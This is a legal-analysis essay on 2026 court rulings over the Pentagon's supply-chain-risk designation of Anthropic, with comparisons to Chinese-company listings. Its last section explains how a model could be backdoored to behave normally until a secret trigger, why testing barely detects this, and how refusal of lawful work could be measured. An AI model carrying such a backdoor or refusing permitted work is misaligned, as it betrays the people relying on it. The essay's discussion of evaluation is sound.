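Three months before the June export order, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. The finding rested on a four-page memorandum written during a contract dispute, and no technical test supported it. A federal judge in California ruled against the finding in August 2026, and an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel finding in September. The two rulings are the best guide so far to what American courts require of an official risk finding that shuts an AI developer out of government business.

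### The dispute over lawful uses

The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. The relationship was good at first, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). The department gave the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms let military users use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but prohibited its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

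That autumn the department asked for the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law was written without AI in mind. He also repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February.

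### The orders and their effects

The next afternoon President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate the company a supply chain risk. He added that nobody who did business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal findings on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice of them the next day.

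Hegseth relied on two statutes. One, 10 U.S.C. 3252, dates from 2010 and lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems. The other, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and gives the heads of federal agencies a similar power over the technology they buy. Challenges under the 2018 act go straight to the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

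Customers reacted within days. The General Services Administration removed Claude from its USAi platform, and the Treasury and several other departments stopped using it. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. One partner switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, although that work was unrelated to defence. Anthropic estimated that if the orders stood, they would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 and between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients. Judge Rita Lin limited the damage by suspending the orders on 26 March.

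The government later conceded that no statute let Hegseth forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic, and argued that the court should therefore assume he had not meant to. Lin held that his social media post was a final agency action anyway, because he had issued it in unqualified terms as head of the department and could enforce it by quietly refusing contracts to companies that disobeyed. Under that reasoning, an agency cannot avoid judicial review just by giving an order on social media.

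### The ruling in California

Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The department's whole analysis was a memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

Nothing in the administrative record explained how Anthropic could shut off a model that the Pentagon had installed. The company presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access a model after installation. Any new version is a separate model that the Pentagon tests and approves before use. The government then dropped the shut-off theory and argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. It also conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other AI model whose workings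 are opaque.

The department had also failed to follow its own procedure. Section 3252 requires the Secretary to determine in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and to tell Congress which ones he considered. Hegseth stated that conclusion, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered an alternative, and he discussed none in his six letters to congressional committees. The department's regulations required the under secretary for intelligence to provide a risk assessment, but Michael, who runs research and engineering, wrote it instead. Lin refused to treat these errors as harmless, because Hegseth might have decided differently with more information.

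She also thought the stated reasons were a pretext. Michael's memorandum was dated 2 March, the first business day after Hegseth had publicly ordered the designation. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here," although officials do not normally hurry to sign a contract with a company they suspect of sabotage.

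To prove unlawful retaliation, Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial motive for government action that would deter an ordinary speaker. Michael's memorandum made this fairly easy, since it listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk from the company had risen. The government could still win by proving that it would have taken the same action without the speech.

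The government said that Anthropic's refusal of the contract terms alone would have led to the same finding. Hegseth's ultimatum supports this, because he had threatened the designation if the company refused. But the ultimatum also undermines the security rationale, since agreeing to the terms would not make a company that might secretly sabotage its software any safer. A disagreement about terms also doesn't explain why the Treasury had to stop using Claude.

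Lin also found that Anthropic was denied due process, because the label came with a loss of eligibility for federal contracts and the company had no chance to respond beforehand. She set aside the section 3252 designation and barred agencies from carrying out the orders, though the department could still choose another supplier. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) objected that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason not to buy Claude, but a weaker reason to call Anthropic a potential saboteur.

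### The ruling in Washington

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April it declined to suspend the section 4713 finding while it considered the case. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtained AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

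At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said that even setting aside the angry rhetoric and the shut-off theory, the department still had a concern because "the model is unpredictable" (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)). Every large AI model is unpredictable. The government's lawyer relied more on trust, and spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines" from Anthropic.

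On 25 September the court upheld the finding two to one. Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the department had "ample support" for concluding that Claude presented a risk covered by the statute, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The department's reasons again came largely from an under secretary's memorandum. The majority did not ask for a test or for evidence that Anthropic had interfered with anything.

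The judges disagreed about whether a supply chain risk requires bad intent. The 2018 act covers the risk that somebody will "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its use. CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in the case, explains in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority gave the verbs neutral dictionary meanings. It read "manipulate" as "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" as "to decline to grant or allow". The court therefore had to consider Anthropic's conduct but not its motives.

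Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the act as aimed at "nefarious actors" who use deception. She wrote that, under the majority's reading, a contractor counts as certain to engage in manipulation if it is "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" that the department considers unreasonable.

The text partly supports each side. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list, which suggests that the others do not require malice. But "manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage, and readers normally interpret a word in a list by the words around it. Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that Congress's own words point to different threats from those the dictionary suggests. Henderson's warning about the consequences is persuasive, because most software licences restrict what a buyer may do. The majority could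 answer that the Secretary must also find exclusion necessary for national security, but that requirement is a weak limit if judges defer to his finding.

### What the wording explains

| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Last verb in the definition | "subvert" | "manipulate" |
| Hostile intent | Needed | Not needed |
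| The department's evidence | Inadequate | Sufficient |
| Anthropic's constitutional claims | Won on retaliation and due process | Lost |

The first three rows explain much of the disagreement over the definition. A judge could consistently hold that Anthropic is not an adversary trying to subvert military systems but is a person able to control how its product works. The government had already told the D.C. Circuit that the findings were "distinct agency actions", as MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reported.

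The difference in the last row apparently comes from how much each court would accept from the department once it invoked national security. The statutes' wording does not explain it. Both statutes require a determination that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, the First Amendment applies to both findings, and Hegseth made them on the same day after the same dispute. The D.C. Circuit said that "assessments of national security" called for more deference. Lin agreed that she owed the government deference, but found that even the maximum could not make up for the lack of any concrete reason to suspect sabotage.

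Judges are badly placed to predict whether a supplier with strong views on autonomous weapons would stay cooperative during a war, so deference makes more sense there than on whether the supplier can reach software on a military network, which engineers can check. Lin was right to ask for evidence of such access, and the government's retreat from the shut-off theory supports her.

### Appeals and what remains in force

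On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the panel had given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The full court grants few such requests. But *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) counts three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panel rulings that favored the executive, and Morse thought a rehearing likely. The request was apparently still undecided when Morse wrote on 20 November.

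For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own information systems, including those contractors build or run for it. Lin's judgment protects Anthropic from the government-wide ban and the boycott unless a higher court suspends the judgment. The Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from California, had paused the government's appeal of her March order until the D.C. Circuit ruled. If the Ninth Circuit takes up the case, it could accept or reject her reading of section 3252 without contradicting the D.C. Circuit, because the two cases involve different statutes. A conflict over retaliation would be harder to avoid and more likely to interest the Supreme Court.

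### The Pentagon's lists of Chinese companies

Chinese companies have fought similar findings for longer. The Pentagon lists firms it believes are linked to China's military, and courts have examined its evidence against several of them.

The phone maker Xiaomi won its challenge to a Pentagon listing in 2021. The department had relied mainly on an award that a Chinese ministry gave Xiaomi's founder and on the company's investment in 5G and artificial intelligence. Judge Rudolph Contreras, who later heard the weighted-blanket case, blocked the listing that March, noting that hundreds of other entrepreneurs had received the award and that both technologies were becoming standard in consumer electronics. The department agreed to remove Xiaomi from the list two months later.

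WuXi AppTec, a drug research and manufacturing company, won a similar order on 7 August 2026. Ropes & Gray (2026) reports that Chief Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found all three of the Defense Department's reasons for the listing factually deficient. His opinion in *Wuxi Apptec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026) compares the listing to a scarlet letter whose message is "keep away".

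The record against Hesai, which makes laser sensors for self-driving cars, was fuller. The department listed it as a Chinese military company in January 2024. After Hesai sued, the department withdrew the listing and immediately issued a new one with more reasons and evidence, which a judge upheld in July 2025. Export Compliance Daily's *DC Court Upholds Hesai's Designation as Chinese Military Company* (2025) describes an article suggesting a link between Hesai and a state company founded to supply electronics to the Chinese military. The department did not add the article to the record until three weeks after Hesai filed for judgment, and it blamed an administrative error. The judge considered the article anyway. An agency can therefore sometimes add to a thin record while the case is pending.

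Hesai won its appeal on 18 August 2026. In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026), the D.C. Circuit held that due process entitled the company to see the unclassified evidence and respond before its listing became final. The listing met the stigma-plus rule because it damaged Hesai's reputation and automatically disqualified it from certain federal contracts, even though Hesai had not named a contract it wanted. The court left the listing in place while the department corrected its procedure, and did not decide whether the evidence was good enough.

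The drone maker DJI had lost its due process claim four days earlier. It had argued only that the listing kept it out of its whole trade, which is harder to prove than the loss of eligibility that Hesai relied on. The court also upheld part of the evidence against DJI, according to *Appeals Court Partially Reverses Ruling in DJI Challenge to Pentagon Designation* (McNabb, 2026).

Five weeks after its Hesai ruling, the same court rejected Anthropic's challenge. Under section 4713, a company normally gets notice and a chance to respond, but an agency can postpone both for an urgent security interest. Anthropic argues in its petition that Hegseth unlawfully skipped these steps. In the Hesai case, the court wanted a specific reason for delaying notice, not just a reference to national security. Urgency is also hard to reconcile with the department's plan to keep using Claude for up to six months.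 The department reaffirmed its finding while the case was pending (MLex's *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*), but in the Hesai case a later chance to object did not excuse the lack of an earlier one.

### What a technical evaluation would have added

The Pentagon already had some relevant tests. Before the department installs a new Claude model, it and outside cloud providers give the model prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its answers with those of earlier models and humans. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests. Michael did not mention them in his memorandum or explain why they would miss hidden biases. The department also audited its existing Anthropic software for malicious changes, and the government did not claim in court that it had found any.

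A useful evaluation would have tested Michael's claims separately. Engineers could have settled the shut-off theory before Hegseth signed anything by checking whether Anthropic had any connection to the installed system. The department could also have tested whether the model itself refused lawful military work. Suppose it had given 400 such tasks to Claude and two rival models, and Claude had refused 60 while the rivals refused five and eight. Michael would then have had evidence of a problem specific to Anthropic's product. If all three had refused about five, the only difference would have been in the contract, and the department could have dealt with that by buying from another company.

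Poisoning is much harder to test for. A developer could in principle train a model to behave normally until it meets a secret trigger, such as a particular phrase. If testers try 10,000 typical prompts without a failure, they can be about 95% confident that the failure rate on such prompts is below 0.03%, but they learn almost nothing about a trigger missing from their prompts. The department could reasonably say that some trust in the supplier is unavoidable, but it would still need a reason to trust Anthropic less than a rival. A comparison of how the companies build, check and deliver new versions would have been better evidence than their statements to the press.

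Evaluators should also be independent of the contract talks. Michael was still negotiating with Anthropic when he assessed the risk it posed, although the regulations assigned that task to another official. Even a good test would have left a judge wondering whether he had chosen it to strengthen his negotiating position. Giving Anthropic the unclassified results and a few days to reply would have exposed the mistake about remote access with little trouble.

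The D.C. Circuit's ruling gives the department little reason to make this effort. If a supplier's restrictions are a supply chain risk, officials can prove the risk by pointing to the contract. The majority's definitions might even cover a safety filter, since a model that refuses a lawful request does not allow that use. The Pentagon could then exclude a developer for the kind of safeguard that the Commerce Department wanted Anthropic to strengthen in June.
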